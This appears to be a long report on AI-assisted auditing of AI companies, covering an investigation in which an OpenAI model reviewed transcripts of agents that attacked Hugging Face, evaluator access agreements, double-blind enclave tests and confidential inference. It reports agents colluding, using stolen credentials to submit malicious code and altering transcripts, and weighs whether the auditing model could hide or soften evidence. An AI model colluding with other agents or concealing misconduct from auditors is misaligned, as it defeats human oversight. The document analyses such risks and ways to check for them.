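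The investigators needed AI because there was too much text for people to read. Many transcripts were several million tokens long. If the average was 2 million, 1,300 transcripts would contain 2.6 billion tokens. A person who reads 20,000 tokens an hour would need 130,000 hours, or about 65 working years. At the highest rate OpenAI allowed, 400 million tokens a minute, Sol could in principle have processed them all in under seven minutes.

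It is less clear why the investigators chose an OpenAI model, or whether OpenAI would have allowed another. Sol was convenient because OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of free use and raised the speed limit tenfold over the three visits. OpenAI also switched off the classifiers that had at first interfered with the work. Similar interference had led Hugging Face to run its own model.

Confidentiality probably made a rival's hosted model unacceptable, whereas using Sol kept the transcripts at OpenAI. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI let the investigators publish only 30 verbatim excerpts of its agents' reasoning, so it seems very unlikely that it would have let them send 1,300 complete transcripts to a competitor such as Anthropic.

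### Whether Sol could have hidden evidence

Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was forbidden, so it might also protect them, or other copies of itself, when reading the evidence. The investigators accepted this objection, writing that they were "not robust to the possibility that these agents were deceptive in their analysis". They also worried that reading about collusion might make Sol more inclined to collude. They noticed no lies, but were not confident they would have detected one.

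The investigators did catch errors and signs of sympathy. One Sol agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In one incident, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-looking description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy of the same model is a poor check on the first. When the investigators asked another Sol agent to review the incident, it suggested that the first might have *overstated* the concern, because other agents had approved the submission.

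Sol evidently didn't conceal the attack as a whole, since the investigators reported with its help that about 700 agents had taken part and that many had recognised they were breaking the rules. The message board and Hugging Face's records also support the account of the main events. Findings that something did *not* happen depend more on Sol's honesty. For example, the investigators found no sign that an agent had succeeded in deleting messages from the board, but they might have reached the same conclusion if Sol had overlooked or hidden such a case.

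The investigators judged that doing similar work without AI would have been "completely infeasible", so the alternative in the time available was a much smaller investigation. Their report is still far better evidence than OpenAI's word alone, but it would be weak protection against a model that was deliberately hiding something.

### Checks on an auditing model

People can read a sample of the evidence themselves. The investigators read many messages and parts of many transcripts, including some chosen at random, but Sol had selected most of the transcript excerpts. Reading those excerpts can show that a summary is exaggerated or too kind, but not what Sol left out. To check for omissions, people have to read a random sample of the passages Sol considered harmless. If 100 of these contain nothing serious, the investigators can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 3 per cent of the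 rest do. That would rule out widespread concealment, but the sample would probably miss a single decisive passage.

Investigators could measure omissions more directly by adding invented misconduct to copies of the transcripts. To test for favouritism, they could attribute the same passage to Sol in one copy and to an unrelated model in another. However, a deceptive model might recognise a poorly disguised fake, report it and still hide the real cases. Real misconduct that people have already confirmed makes a better test, and the OpenAI investigation produced some cases of this kind. One of Sol's sweeps looked for altered transcripts and missed several cases, including one involving the agent that had founded the main message board. The investigators thought the complexity of the evidence explained most of the misses.

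An open-weight model from an unrelated developer, such as GLM-5.2, would be less likely to share Sol's sympathies and could run on a server at OpenAI's offices. It would be much slower than OpenAI's own service, so it would have to read only a sample of the transcripts. Many transcripts would also exceed its maximum context, and it would have to read those in pieces.

Two readers also make it possible to estimate how much both missed. Suppose Sol flags 90 real cases of misconduct in a sample, the second model flags 60, and 50 of these are the same. Between them they have found 100. The second model found 50 of Sol's 90 cases, or 56 per cent. If it found the same share of all the cases in the sample, the total would be

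90 × 60 / 50 = 108,

so about eight would remain undetected. The true number would probably be higher, because both models are likely to miss the subtlest cases. If Sol was hiding cases, the ones that only the second model flagged would be the first place to look.

### OpenAI's right to redact

OpenAI agreed from the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and main terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information from their report. The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Their private version for OpenAI included more than 100 verbatim excerpts of agents' reasoning, many of which they had to paraphrase in the public version. OpenAI also removed some figures and details of how it had trained and used the internal model.

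OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. They disclosed that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that a report that made OpenAI regret its invitation might discourage others from inviting outsiders. They wrote that this pressure influenced some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, although they stood by their conclusions. Readers can judge this influence less easily than a redaction because nothing in the text shows which passages it affected.

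The investigators published their analysis on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its report. The analysis was 91 pages long and OpenAI's report 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and their agreement didn't cover checking its claims.

### How METR protects confidential information

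The investigators left with knowledge of OpenAI's systems, and METR also works with Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Each company therefore relies on METR to keep its secrets from the other. According to METR's published description of its safeguards, dated February 2026, it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within METR, and marks Slack channels and documents with their level.

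The strictest rules cover unreleased models. METR gives each one an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff use it even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. They call the developer the "playful-panda lab". Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can generate or see its answers, and they keep their analysis code in a separate copy that other staff can't open.

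Many of the leaks METR tries to prevent are accidental. A meeting title on the screen outside a conference room can reveal a company's name. A researcher who denies having access to one model but declines to comment on another may reveal that they have access to the second. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR logs and reviews each slip and near miss.

METR also has a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside auditor examined the design of its security controls at one point in time. A Type II report would also test whether the controls worked over a period of months. METR (2026) reports two security incidents in the first half of the year. In March, attackers stole a key for public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed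 by mistake. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information. An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target, which is a good reason to leave raw transcripts at the company that produced them.

METR's description doesn't mention whether staff may put one developer's material into another company's model. The access rules suggest that they shouldn't without permission, because the second company would receive information that METR withholds even from most of its own staff. But employees who know the rules about who may see a document might not think of an AI assistant as a recipient.

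Working on site reduces this risk but does not remove it. After the first visit, OpenAI sent the investigators' unfinished draft to their outside accounts, and they edited it off site. If one of them had asked Claude to tidy a paragraph, Anthropic could have received findings that OpenAI had not yet reviewed. A developer that admits outside investigators should state which models they may use on drafts and notes, as well as on the original evidence.

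### Access terms in late 2026

Companies began to offer longer visits after the Hugging Face attack. In October Anthropic gave METR staff what it calls "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six people received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic argues that some evidence could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training.

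Reports published on 5 November show how much a company can withhold even without a veto. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and estimated that it was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Much of this work took place before the October announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's statement that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), part of the same assessment, explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

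METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models it reviewed had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds. The public can read that conclusion but can't check all of the reasoning behind it. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, had warned about this in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on "opaque judgment".

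Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic, the company METR was assessing, gave METR free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR probably used them on Claude. If so, its findings about Anthropic's models depended partly on one of those models, much as the August findings had depended on Sol.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The organisations can publish their own findings, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. In September, OpenAI had asked for time to fix problems before assessors published them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A short delay makes sense for a security fault that attackers could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding about how a model behaves, unless publishing it would show people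 how to misuse the model.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's plans for all four organisations and Apollo's terms for publication.

| Assessor and company | Staff or length | Access | Particular limits on publication |
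|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Employee-like | Narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Employees' remarks need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| METR at OpenAI | | Saved versions and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected alignment tests | No results about internal-only models |
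| Goodfire at OpenAI | | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | |

OpenAI proposed giving METR access to one reinforcement learning run, in which a model is trained by rewarding its successful attempts at a task. METR could choose its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's work is closer to consulting because it is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns.

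The model behind most of the attack was internal-only, so Transluce's restriction on such models would have barred the August investigators from publishing their results about it. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can press OpenAI to act on them. The public would still not learn of a serious fault in an unreleased model unless OpenAI or the committee disclosed it.

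Apollo is allowed to explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But if an employee tells Apollo about an undocumented problem, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, so readers at least know that evidence is missing.

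Critics thought OpenAI's terms fell well short of the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that such work had no established standards, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to employees it had not approved in advance. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

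Transluce may bring some of its own tools and evaluations, while OpenAI provides the devices and pays for the computing. This could allow a second auditing model on site, but Transluce's announcement doesn't mention one. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and has promised to report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. If it asked to install another developer's open-weight model for auditing, readers would learn whether OpenAI had allowed it.

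## Google's double-blind test of a Gemini model

When assessors work on a developer's premises and machines, the developer's secrets stay safe, but the developer can usually see what the assessors are looking for. This is a problem for evaluators who must keep their test questions secret. In the summer of 2026, Google and four partners tried an arrangement meant to protect both sides. Two of the partners tested a Gemini model with prompts hidden from Google, on hardware that hid the model's weights from the testers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) described the method on 27 August.

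The hosted model in this case was being tested, not used for auditing, but the evaluators faced the same confidentiality problem as an auditor who sends a client's code to a provider.

### Why evaluators hide their prompts

An evaluator who tests a proprietary model through its owner's API reveals every prompt to the owner. The evaluator could instead ask for a copy of the weights, but owners rarely share them, and Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights just to protect a benchmark. A contract that forbids logging makes the API safer, but the evaluator still has to trust that no copy of the prompts is used in a later training run. Bucknall and colleagues, who defined the mutual privacy problem, consider the evaluators' side particularly overlooked.

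Leaked test data seems to be common. Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 31 models and, according to Trask and colleagues, found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), that study was about mathematical reasoning, and its abstract doesn't give that fraction. Trask and colleagues also cite Schaeffer and colleagues (2026), who found that leaked test data raises scores, and that the increase grows with the amount of leaked data and the size of the model.

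Safety tests are probably vulnerable in the same way. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10 per cent of 1,000 test prompts. The developer then trains it to refuse 300 of those prompts, chosen at random, and the training doesn't change its answers to any others. The model will now give about 70 harmful answers on the test, so its measured rate falls to about 7 per cent, but it will still give harmful answers to 10 per cent of new prompts.

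Benchmarks that stay secret appear to last longer. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium, reports that 26 AI benchmarks had a median longevity score of 5 out of 100 under an independent framework. MLCommons' own safety benchmark, AILuminate, scored 75. AILuminate has 24,000 human-written prompts, and MLCommons keeps further sets in reserve to replace prompts that have been in use for a while.

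Secrecy does not stop a developer from inflating its score by testing many variants of a model and reporting only the best result. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would still tend to be about two standard deviations above the average. The same could happen with a double-blind test if the evaluator agreed to repeat it for every variant, so the evaluator would need to limit the number of runs or publish the results of all of them.

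### How a secure enclave works

A company that rents a cloud server normally has to trust the cloud operator not to read what is on the machine, and not to swap in different software and send back false results. A secure enclave is meant to prevent both. Trask and colleagues explain how this works on chips with Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP.

Memory encryption stops the cloud operator from reading the data. Each time an enclave starts, the processor creates a new key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in working memory. The key stays in dedicated hardware that no software can read, and the processor destroys it when the enclave stops. An employee of the operator who copied the contents of the memory chips would get only encrypted data. Software inside the enclave also encrypts anything it writes to disk.

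Proving which software is running starts in the factory, where the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from these numbers and uses it to sign messages. Anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. The manufacturer publishes certificates for these public keys, so an outsider can tell that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leaked, a fake enclave could pass as a real one.

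The chip then has to identify its software. It uses a hash, a short number computed from a file that changes completely if the file changes at all. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the word `hello` gives a number that begins 2cf24dba, and `Hello` gives one that begins 185f8db3. Each layer of software hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. In simplified form, each measurement *m* combines the previous one with the next layer:

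*m*<sub>i</sub> = hash(*m*<sub>i−1</sub>, layer<sub>i</sub>).

The last value therefore depends on every layer. The chip signs the measurements in an attestation report, which outsiders can check. The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. Users set up their encrypted connection with that key. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could show users a genuine report from one machine and collect their data on another.

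A measurement is useful only to someone who knows which software produces it. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the public source code gets a bit-for-bit identical file and therefore the same measurement. Users can compile it themselves or rely on somebody they trust, and one person who publishes a different value is enough to expose a substituted program. *Confidential Computing Transparency* (2024) takes the stricter view that attestation alone is not enough evidence for trust unless users build and install the whole software stack themselves and can also have the hardware reviewed.

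Before sending anything to the enclave, each user checks that:

1. the report's signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate;
2. the report includes a random number the user has just chosen, so that it can't be an old report replayed;
3. every measurement matches the value the user expects.

The system still requires some trust in the processor's manufacturer, because the processor's lowest layers of code are closed-source and nobody outside the company can rebuild them. That code is the same for every customer, so a cloud operator can't alter it to target a particular one. Researchers have also found ways to attack enclave hardware.

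Attestation doesn't make unsafe software safe. If the enclave's operating system allows remote logins, an administrator could sign in after the chip has issued its report and change the program. Enclave systems therefore disable remote login and restrict outgoing messages. The chip takes its measurements as the software loads, so catching a later change would require continued checking during the test. This casts doubt on Trask and colleagues' speculation that if an advanced model tampered with its own test software, the hash would stop matching and the enclave would halt.

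### Hiding each side's secrets from the other

An enclave on its own protects a customer from the cloud operator, but a double-blind test also has to protect two customers of the same machine from each other. Trask and colleagues start with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires could agree on a short open-source program that reads both balances, outputs who is richer, deletes everything and shuts down. Each would check that the enclave was running this program before sending their balance.

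Testing a model is harder because each side may also want to hide some of its code. The program that runs the model reveals the model's architecture, and the evaluator's grading program may reveal how to pass the test. But if one side hides its code, the other can't safely approve it.

Trask and colleagues' solution relies on the fact that even a secret program consists of basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that are not secret. The model's owner can black out how it has arranged these operations. A tool called syft-restrict then confirms that the hidden part calls only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. In a simplified example, the evaluator might see this:

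```python
def layer(x, weights):
    # [35 lines redacted by the model's owner]
    # checked: calls only torch.matmul, torch.add, torch.softmax
    return result
```

PySyft, open-source software from the nonprofit OpenMined, manages the whole procedure:

1. The owner prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the prompts and any grading code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
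3. Both request an attestation report and check it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each can upload a mock version of its secret, such as a fake model that accepts the same inputs and returns made-up answers. The other side uses the mock to write and test its code.
5. Each uploads its real code, with any redactions, and its model or prompts.
6. Each reviews and approves the other's code.
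7. The enclave runs the code only after both approvals, and sends the result to whichever side they agreed should receive it.

The list of permitted functions prevents hidden code from opening a network connection, but the code could still try to conceal data in the result. The risk therefore depends on who receives the result and how large it is. If an evaluator takes away 5,000 answers of 500 tokens each, at four bytes per token, the answers total 10 megabytes. If the model's weights take up 40 gigabytes, the answers could contain at most 0.025 per cent of them.

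A test set is far easier to conceal. A thousand prompts of 200 tokens each are less than a megabyte, so even a short report could contain a good share of them. Sending the results only to the evaluator prevents the prompts from leaking this way.

### What the partners tested

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the group behind *Frontier AI Auditing*, ran one test with AILuminate prompts supplied by MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content harmful in Singapore. Both tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google had released in July 2025 as the fastest and cheapest model in its Gemini 2.5 family. By August 2026 it was well behind Google's best, though Trask and colleagues call it "frontier-class". The tests were still serious because the model's weights were a trade secret.

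The AILuminate prompts came from the reserve set, and no model had processed them before. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The enclave ran on Google Cloud, using one Nvidia H100 graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory and a host processor with Intel TDX.

AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and had its own staff grade them. If the staff had used a hosted Gemini model to help grade, Google would have received the material after all.

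Trask and colleagues published no scores and did not say how many prompts they used. AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research. Any example quoted in such a report could reveal a prompt, so AVERI had to decide how much detail Google needed to fix a fault. Without published results, outsiders also can't compare the model's behaviour in the enclave with its behaviour through the ordinary API.

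The partners were not entirely independent of Google. AVERI took no payment for the test and refuses cash from frontier AI companies, but it accepts free API credits from several, including Google DeepMind. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* names Google as one of PySyft's early funders. Half of the technical report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation.

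### How far AVERI had to trust Google

The pilot fell short of the design in ways that all made AVERI rely more on Google. Most directly, the code that ran Gemini still included some proprietary functions that AVERI could not inspect, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted. To use only the permitted functions, Google would have had to rebuild the model from layers found in open-source libraries, which the team judged too large a task.

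For that part of the code, AVERI had to rely on the surrounding system to prevent leaks. The program serving Gemini communicated through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't prove that hidden code had no other way to leak data.

AVERI also couldn't fully check the operating system. Google publishes the system's source code and expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody else can compile the source and get an identical file. AVERI could confirm that the enclave was running the version Google had published, but it relied on Google and the outside validators for the claim that this version matched the source code.

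Trask and colleagues' general argument for enclaves is that a cloud operator would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to cheat. This is reassuring when the operator has no stake in the test, but in the pilot the operator was Google, which was not supposed to see the prompts. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report, so it might not have needed Intel's help to deceive AVERI.

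Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) claim in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This is too strong for the system the partners used. Google had no ordinary way to see the prompts. To get them, it would probably have had to plan a deception involving staff who build its cloud or its models.

When prompts are readable only inside a temporary enclave, most of the ways they could accidentally end up in training data, such as through a forgotten log or a shared storage folder, don't exist. The pilot is therefore considerably better than a no-logging contract for an evaluator who mainly worries about carelessness, but it offers less to one who suspects the owner of cheating.

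Another cloud company could host the enclave, or an organisation independent of Google could verify the attestation. Google might hesitate to put its weights in a competitor's data centre, even if they were encrypted. Independent verification seems easier to arrange, though the code would still be uninspected.

### The 2024 pilot and Attestable Audits

OpenMined had already tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the UK AI Security Institute), using an enclave in Microsoft's cloud. The 2024 team had a more independent host than the Gemini team, but it had no secrets to protect because both sides used public stand-ins. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes running GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on five rows of a biology dataset. The researcher who proposed the test could see the model's whole architecture, which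 a company would want to hide for a real product.

A model's owner could submit an unusually safe version for testing and sell customers another. In their account of the Gemini pilot, Trask and colleagues describe no check that the weights in the enclave were the ones Google used for its customers. AVERI could have sent the same harmless prompts to the enclave and to the public API and compared the answers, but similar answers would not prove that the weights were identical. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that deals with this problem, which they describe in *Attestable Audits*.

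Attestable Audits connects the test to the model that people later use. The enclave hashes the weights, the audit code and the test data, runs the test, and publishes a signed statement in a public log that ties those hashes to the score. When a customer later uses the model in another enclave, that enclave runs the model only if its weights have the same hash. Customers can confirm which model they are using and how it scored without seeing the weights or the test.

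| | 2024 pilot | Attestable Audits, 2025 | Gemini pilot, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B, compressed | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Test data | Five rows of CAMEL-bio | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | Unused AILuminate prompts; Singapore's private prompts |
| Were the model and test secret? | No | No | Yes |
| Processor | Nvidia H100, with an AMD host | Ordinary processor cores | Nvidia H100, with an Intel host |
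| Cloud operator | Microsoft | AWS | Google |
| Check that customers get the tested model | None described | Matching hashes | None described |

The prototype needed a compressed model because the enclaves had little memory. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of questions correctly in the enclave, compared with 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. The two models had almost the same results on a test of toxic replies, at 2.4 and 2.6 per cent, or about 12 and 13 replies in 500.

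A company that sells the full model can have an enclave certify that the compressed version was made from it. The two versions may still respond differently to some dangerous requests, so the safety score strictly applies only to the version tested.

### What an enclave adds to the cost

Trask and colleagues put the overhead of an enclave at less than 5 per cent, a figure they took from an earlier Nvidia publication and did not measure in the pilot. Attestable Audits was much more expensive. The table applies Schnabl and colleagues' measured speeds and prices to a test of 5,000 prompts with 500-token answers, or 2.5 million output tokens.

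| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Time for the test | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 15.7 days | $145 |
| Four cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 | 14.2 days | $65 |
| Eight cores, no enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 | 8.2 days | $75 |
| Graphics processor, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 3.4 hours | $3 |

Schnabl and colleagues report an overhead of 21.7 times the cost of a graphics processor, but that figure is for four ordinary processor cores without an enclave. With the enclave, the ratio is about 48, based on their figures. Most of the extra cost comes from using ordinary cores instead of a graphics processor. On four cores, the enclave reduced speed by only about 10 per cent, and it doubled the cost mainly because it needed a larger machine.

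Newer measurements on graphics processors are close to Nvidia's figure for ordinary use. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report tests of the enclave service run by their company, Tinfoil. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight H200 processors, and the enclave made normal operation 6.7 per cent slower. The test also shows that enclaves can now hold models far too large for the single processor in the Gemini pilot, although the largest proprietary models may need several connected servers.

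An enclave slows deeper audits more. When Pour Demain attached vllm-lens, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that copies out a model's activations, the enclave added 33 per cent to the running time. An enclave on these processors has to encrypt communication between the main processor and the graphics processors, which slows that communication but barely affects calculation. Normally the main processor records the hundreds of instructions needed for each token and replays them with a single command. The tool has to interrupt the model at each layer, so it turns the recording off, and every instruction then crosses the encrypted link separately.

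The inspection tool slows a run considerably even without an enclave. In a second set of measurements, a run took 0.445 seconds normally and 1.567 seconds with the tool attached. Adding the enclave raised the time to 2.168 seconds, almost five times the original. An auditor planning such a test should therefore expect most of the added time to come from the inspection tool. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a version that interrupts only the layers under study would recover some of the lost speed.

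The human work is likely to be a bigger burden than the computing. The 2024 team needed 28 minutes and 3 seconds on a joint call to write, review and approve a test of five rows. Moving the files and running the model took only 71 seconds of that. Trask and colleagues likewise found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck in 2026. They hope to make the checks automatic and as simple as the lock icon in a web browser.

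Demand for such tests may soon grow. MINT Research reports that an Illinois law will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from January 2028. The law does not require enclaves. A developer that used one could probably reuse its legal agreements from year to year, but the evaluator would have to review any changes to the code that runs the model before approving another test.

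## Hosted models that run inside secure enclaves

Google's partners used an enclave to test a Gemini model without showing Google their prompts. The same kind of hardware can run an auditing model so that the company hosting it can't read the client's code. Providers call this private or confidential inference. It protects prompts while the model runs, when zero data retention (ZDR) leaves them readable.

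### One request through OpenPcc

*OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source system built on Intel processors and Nvidia graphics processors that anyone can buy. The prototype ran Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. If an auditor's agent sent the system the password file from the earlier example, the request would go as follows.

1. When the server's enclave starts, it creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
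2. The auditor's laptop asks for an attestation. A gateway, which routes traffic but cannot decrypt it, forwards the request to the enclave. The enclave collects signed reports from the Intel and Nvidia chips, and Intel's verification service turns them into one signed token that also covers the enclave's public key.
3. The laptop checks the token's signature, then whether the hardware and software it describes are acceptable. Finally it checks that the public key it received is the one in the token.
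4. The laptop encrypts the prompt with a key that only it and the enclave can derive. The gateway sees where the message is going but not what it contains.
5. The enclave decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer. Before the answer leaves, the enclave wipes the prompt and the model's working memory, from which researchers have managed to reconstruct prompts.

The prototype is less complete than the paper's comparison table suggests. The table lists OpenPcc as having all seven properties that a confidential service should have, but two of them are still future work. Nobody has built the relay that would hide the customer's network address. The server starts from an ordinary Debian image that outsiders can't reproduce bit for bit, so an auditor who installed the prototype today would still have to trust whoever prepared that image. The laptop's software also accepts processors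 that Intel lists as out of date.

### Apple's and Google's services

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Google's Private AI Compute does similar work for Google's products. *OpenPcc* criticises both because the company that runs each service also vouches for its hardware. Apple designs the chips and runs the certificate authority that identifies them, so a dishonest insider with enough access could undermine both the service and the evidence that it is safe.

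The second criticism concerns the software. Apple publishes the programs its servers run in a public log but releases only part of their source code, so outsiders can inspect a program without being able to rebuild it. Google publishes neither the programs nor their source code, but it has released a summary of an outside security review.

| | Apple | Google | OpenPcc prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
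| Who vouches for the hardware | Apple | Google, and AMD for the main processor | Intel and Nvidia |
| What outsiders can inspect | Running programs and part of the source | A summary of an outside review | Source code, but no reproducible image |
| Hides who sent a request | Yes, with an outside relay | Yes | Not yet |

The paper contradicts itself about Google. It criticizes Google for vouching for its own hardware, but its table gives Google full marks for separating the two roles. Partial marks would seem fairer, since Google combines AMD processors with its own AI chips. The criticism of Apple is sound, but Apple's public log still makes cheating riskier because researchers can examine every program Apple says it runs.

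### How much slower the model runs

OpenPcc's encryption and checks add little overhead on a single H100. Over 16 combinations of prompt length and workload, the median delay before the first word of an answer rose by 6.73 per cent, and the median writing speed fell by 3.78 per cent. In the worst case, a single very short prompt, the answer took 28.9 per cent longer to start. Obtaining an attestation takes about two seconds, but the laptop can reuse it for five minutes. Spread over 200 requests, the attestation adds about 11 milliseconds to each.

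Larger models can do as well if engineers configure the software carefully. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran a 229-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's newer B200 processors. The enclave slowed it by about 1.5 per cent on four processors and 3 per cent on eight. With badly configured software, the loss was 30 to 40 per cent. Both researchers work for a confidential-computing company, though they published the unfavourable figures too.

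Code audits may fall towards the slower end of that range. An auditing agent often reads a 4,000-token file and replies with a one-line command, and Asad and Grunseid found that long prompts with short answers can also be slow.

Wiping the working memory after each request could require far more computation than the encryption. OpenPcc's experiment hardly shows this because its longest test prompt had 1,024 tokens. In the earlier session that opens 25 files, a provider with prompt caching processes each file only once, for a total of 100,000 tokens. If the enclave wipes its memory after each request, the model has to process the whole conversation again at every step, for a total of 1.3 million tokens. An enclave could keep its working memory until the session ends, but the client's code would then stay in memory longer.

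### What an auditor can use in late 2026

Of the leading developers, OpenAI is the closest to offering its best models this way. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced Private Inference at its developer conference on 29 September and began testing it with a small group of business customers on 25 November. The article describes the models as OpenAI's most powerful but does not name them. Companies can register their interest, but OpenAI has given no date for general release. *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that OpenAI has not announced a price either.

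The confidential-inference design that Anthropic published with Pattern Labs is not sold as a service. Apple's and Google's systems serve their own products, so an auditor can't simply connect a coding agent to them.

Cohere, a Canadian developer, added enclaves to Model Vault, a service that gives each customer its own installation of a Cohere model. Cohere says that neither it nor the cloud host can see the data (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). It plans to publish the full serving software so that outsiders can check the claim.

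For most auditors, the practical choice is an open-weight model on a service such as Tinfoil, Phala or NEAR AI. Tinfoil has run GLM-5.1 in its enclaves. The auditor avoids buying a server but gets roughly the same model it could have run on its own hardware, which is several months behind the best hosted models.

Developers of proprietary models have their own reason to want enclaves, because their weights could run in someone else's data centre without the host being able to copy them. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a procedure in which the developer releases the key to its encrypted weights only after verifying the enclave, and the customer sends data only after verifying it too. An auditor could then choose a host with no connection to the model's developer.

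### Breaches in November 2026

Recent breaches of enclave services have exploited their software. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone using them. The reseller OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala. Phala's breached server had been running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave's protection, and the intruder had also got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the enclave.

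OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, and sent none after 11 November. An auditor then using Phala through OpenRouter would have lost access partway through the work.

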